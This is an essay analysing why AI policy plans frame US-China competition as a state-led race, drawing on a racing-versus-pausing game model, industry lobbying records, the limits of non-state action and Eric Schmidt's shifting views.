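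The contrast fits the belief explanation, but Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against AI regulation, so commercial interest could also explain his position. The timing also fits the belief explanation poorly, since the main chip controls came a month before ChatGPT. But some officials were already thinking about AGI. In 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, organised a simulation of an AI arms race in the White House Situation Room, according to a summary of The Verge's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*. The simulation covered trade wars, real wars and the possible arrival of AGI, and its results are still classified.

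Experts disagree most about the strategic monopoly. *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026) reports the economist Jason Furman's view that being first will matter only in some areas, while an AI that escapes control would be everyone's problem. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear deterrent. Defence ties do not always lead to belief in a race. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis by a Vienna institute in cooperation with the defence ministry, calls the contest "the race that isn't one". Austria has no prospect of winning such a race, which may make it easier for analysts there to doubt that one exists.

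### A model of racing and pausing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show how much can depend on beliefs alone. Their model, published in May, has two self-interested countries and no careers, donors or lobbyists. Two of the seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model makes these assumptions:

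- Each country chooses once, either to race or to pause.
- A country that races is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control. A country that pauses is slower, but if it wins its superintelligence is safe.
- A safe win is worth 1. A country whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. When *W* is 1, the winner takes everything.
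- A loss of control costs both countries *C*, which can be much greater than 1.
- σ stands for technological uncertainty. When σ is low, a small lead or a little extra speed goes a long way towards deciding the race.

Take two equally capable countries, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its advantage in speed is 0.15 ÷ 0.1, or 1.5, and its chance of winning is:

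1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−1.5) ≈ 82%

Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), since it gains 1 if the win is safe and loses *C* if it is not. Working out the other cases in the same way gives one country's payoffs:

| *C* | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Both race or both pause |
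| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

When *C* is 1, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both paused. When *C* is 5, each does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on trust. When *C* is 10, each would pause even if the other raced. The outcome changes at *C* values of 1.59 and 8.86.

Weaker belief in a strategic monopoly makes a pause easier to reach. If a safe loser keeps half the prize (*W* = 0.5), these thresholds fall to 0.29 and 3.93. Doubling σ has a similar effect, because extra speed then helps less.

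When one country has a large lead, it may pause while the other races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader does best by pausing, since it will probably win anyway, but the follower races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. This is a reason to doubt that a bigger American lead would make the whole contest safer.

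The model's pause is much milder than a real moratorium, because a country that pauses keeps working slowly and safely and may still win. Suppose instead that pausing means building nothing, with *W* still at 1. Both countries get 0 if both stop, while a country that races alone is certain to win and gets 0.85 − 0.15*C*. A joint halt is then stable only when *C* is above 5.67, compared with 1.59 in the original model. If its rival races, a country gets −0.15*C* by stopping and 0.425 − 0.15*C* by racing, so racing is better however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan found the same problem in a race with no second strike. Under these assumptions, a country would halt only if it could trust or verify that its rival had stopped.

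Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see *C* as high. They point to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that followed. Their evidence dates mostly from 2023 and 2024 and includes a Biden executive order that Trump revoked on his first day back in office. More recent signs are at least partly encouraging. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen in November 2026, where leaders expected to continue talks on AI.

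Governments can carry out either a race or a pause, so two authors with identical careers could propose a crash programme and a worldwide halt because one puts *C* at 1 and the other at 10. Researchers could test this by asking authors for their estimates and checking whether these predict their plans better than their CVs do. But an author's job may also shape their estimates. An official who reads intelligence about China every morning may come to expect the worst of it, and a comparison that held beliefs constant would then hide part of the job's effect.

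### Who promoted the race

If industry interest explains the focus on states, people's positions should follow what their companies sell. The most detailed evidence comes from *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu's article for Transformer, based largely on the study, uses newspaper advertisements, industry papers, congressional testimony and press reports to show what technology companies were asking for when they warned about China.

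| Year | Who warned about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, speaking to intelligence officials | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, speaking to the Senate | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2024 | A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz | The defeat of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests |
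| 2024 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | A coalition of allies that would limit rivals' access to chips |
| 2025 | OpenAI, in comments on the AI Action Plan | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

Palantir and Scale AI also used the threat from China to argue for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale's Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "must win the AI war". Two months later he co-authored the MAIM paper.

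These people agreed that China was a threat but disagreed on how the government should respond. Amodei called selling advanced chips to China "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), while Nvidia argued that America wins by sharing its technology. Phenomenal World (2025) links the loosening of chip controls to technology businesses that had little more to gain from the restrictions and were looking for customers abroad.

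The race framing has often been used to argue for less government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how this framing encouraged American politicians to give up safety rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, where the head of one AI company warned that a "state-driven approach" like China's would seriously harm the public. The AI Now Institute finds the same framing in arguments against antitrust and privacy rules, and in demands for more public support for AI development.

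Industry interest explains the race framing better than it explains government-centred plans, because companies would be expected to welcome the state as a customer, funder and guard against spies, but not as an owner or licensing authority. Amodei's proposal to let the government block risky training runs is an exception, unless Sacks is right about Amodei's motives.

Technology companies and the security establishment seem to have influenced each other. Altman told the officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", but one of them later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. The same year, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS warned in a sponsored magazine article that America faced a contest as important as the space race. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, asked technology companies to work with the military on AI. The government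 imposed the 2022 chip controls despite strong opposition from industry.

*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, gives more weight to the state. It finds that officials and policy commentators largely drove the framing because they saw AI as central to national security and ideological competition. The two accounts are compatible if security officials made China a priority and companies learned to attach their own requests to it. People also carried ideas between industry and government. By the time Michael Kratsios had gone from Scale AI to a senior White House post and Krishnan had arrived from Andreessen Horowitz, the industry and the security establishment were hard to tell apart.

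The evidence in Liu's article shows what companies wanted, but not how much difference they made. It concentrates on people who used the framing and does not count those who had the same interests but kept quiet. A stronger test would be to date each new phrase, such as "AI arms race", in company and Pentagon documents to see who used it first. The article does criticise CSET and RAND, two of the organisations that Liu thinks helped to shape Biden's policy, even though Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded them.

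The order of events also matters when judging whether personal interests explain a plan. Leopold Aschenbrenner published his case for a government project in June 2024 and shortly afterwards launched a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The fund did not exist when he published the essay, so it could not have paid him to write it, although he may already have been planning the fund. He might also have invested in chips and energy simply because he believed his own forecast.

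The evidence counts against the claim that the race framing is mainly a factual response to Chinese policy. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute. A five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage concluding that the real race to AGI is mostly between companies based in America. None of this shows whether the framing's promoters were seeking profit or were sincerely wrong.

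### What only states can do

The simplest explanation for the focus on states is that the task requires it. Only a state can lawfully use force abroad, close its borders to chips, run a secret intelligence service or sign a binding treaty. If so, a well-informed outsider would write much the same plan as a former general. This fits the earlier comparison, in which all five plans by authors without ties were government-centred.

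That evidence is partly circular, because a plan counts as government-centred only if a state has to take the decisive step. A more useful question is which parts of a typical plan someone other than a state could carry out.

| Task | What companies or standards bodies can do | What they need a state for |
|---|---|---|
| Test models | Run the tests and agree on common methods | Tests that use secret information, and access to labs that refuse |
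| Hold back a dangerous model | Delay or limit their own releases | Stopping a competitor from releasing a similar one |
| Protect models from theft | Pay for better security | Warnings from intelligence agencies |
| Keep chips from a rival | Check buyers and build location checks into chips | Making every seller comply |
| Inspect a rival's data centres | Design the equipment | Getting the inspectors in |
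| Stop a foreign project | Almost nothing lawful | Force, sabotage or sanctions |

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model is a good example of what a company can do alone. ChinaTechNews' *AI wars* (2026), an opinion column, says the company voluntarily held the model back so that others could first fix security flaws it had exposed. But the column says Anthropic did this to limit its own liability, which companies fear because courts can make them pay. The delay also gave no lasting protection, because Anthropic had no control over the release of GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that rivalled Mythos at hacking.

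The merits argument is therefore strong for chip controls, inspections and foreign threats, but much weaker for testing. A standards body could set the tests, outside evaluators could run them, and insurers could refuse to cover labs that failed. A government might still have to make the tests compulsory, but an ordinary regulator could do that. A plan that gives the whole process to a security agency needs a further justification, such as secrecy.

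The argument also does little to explain why authors with ties more often treat China as an opponent. Sabotage and treaties both require a state, so the need for a state is no reason to prefer one over the other. Having a power also doesn't mean that using it will work. The United States can legally block chip exports, but that has not stopped smuggling.

### People who changed their plans or jobs

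Following one person over time holds much of their background fixed. Eric Schmidt is the best person to follow because he has published on the subject for years.

In 2021 Schmidt's commission wanted to win the competition with China through public spending, military adoption of AI and a two-generation lead in chips. In *The AI Revolution and Strategic Competition with China*, written while he was chair, he also called on democracies to unite against a new form of authoritarianism. The following spring, his *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* (2022) gave more attention to the influence of foreign network platforms in American society. He also saw a tension at home between the government's desire for American technology to lead the world and critics' desire to use antitrust law against the companies that produced it.

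By March 2025 Schmidt was warning against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence and proposing MAIM. That December, in *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, he said America would have to compete "on all fronts" (Schmidt, 2025). He wanted more energy for data centres, wider use of AI by smaller businesses and a return to leadership in open-source models. Companies would do much of that work. In mid-2026, according to ZN.UA's *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»*, he said that export restrictions had failed to stop China and that it was only half a year behind.

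In October 2026 he published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* with the historian Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral candidate at Oxford. Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a Chinese translation with a summary, sets out their argument that America and China are building rival "AI empires". America has the best chips and models but too little electricity, and China has the reverse problem. Each can afford only two of technological leadership, global military commitments and generous welfare. He and his co-authors suggest arms control to reduce tension, with limits on models that could carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons, but admit that it would be hard to monitor.

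Schmidt described the United States and China as competitors throughout, but he moved from favouring spending and chip controls to threats of sabotage, and then to economic competition and arms control. His main ties, to the commission and SCSP, date from 2021 or earlier, so they can't easily explain why he changed his mind in 2025 or 2026. New evidence could explain the change, since DeepSeek had shown how close behind China was and he was disappointed with the chip controls.

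Schmidt's co-authors may also explain some of the changes. Hendrycks led the MAIM paper, Ferguson has spent much of his career writing about empires, and the commission's report had to satisfy 15 people. Comparing Schmidt's work over time also cannot explain why he kept focusing on rivalry between states. That focus might come from his years advising the Pentagon, his investments or a belief he already held in 2021.

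Officials who join frontier labs offer another comparison, because they have a new employer but the same government experience. Transformer reports that WIRED named Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan among the people behind the 2022 chip controls. Chhabra now works for Anthropic, and Buchanan advises it, though he is not known to have joined its staff. In later testimony, Chhabra still called for protecting America's lead, and Buchanan's article still supported chip controls.

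Neither man softened his position after leaving government, which counts against the idea that officials support controls only to please their superiors. But both went to work for Anthropic, which also wanted strict controls, so their new jobs gave them no reason to change. The company may have hired them because they already agreed with it.

An official who had supported the controls and then joined Nvidia would be a better test. If that person kept defending the controls, belief would look like the stronger explanation, while a sudden change of mind would suggest that the job mattered more. Such cases will be rare, because Nvidia has little reason to hire committed opponents of its sales to China, and they have little reason to apply.
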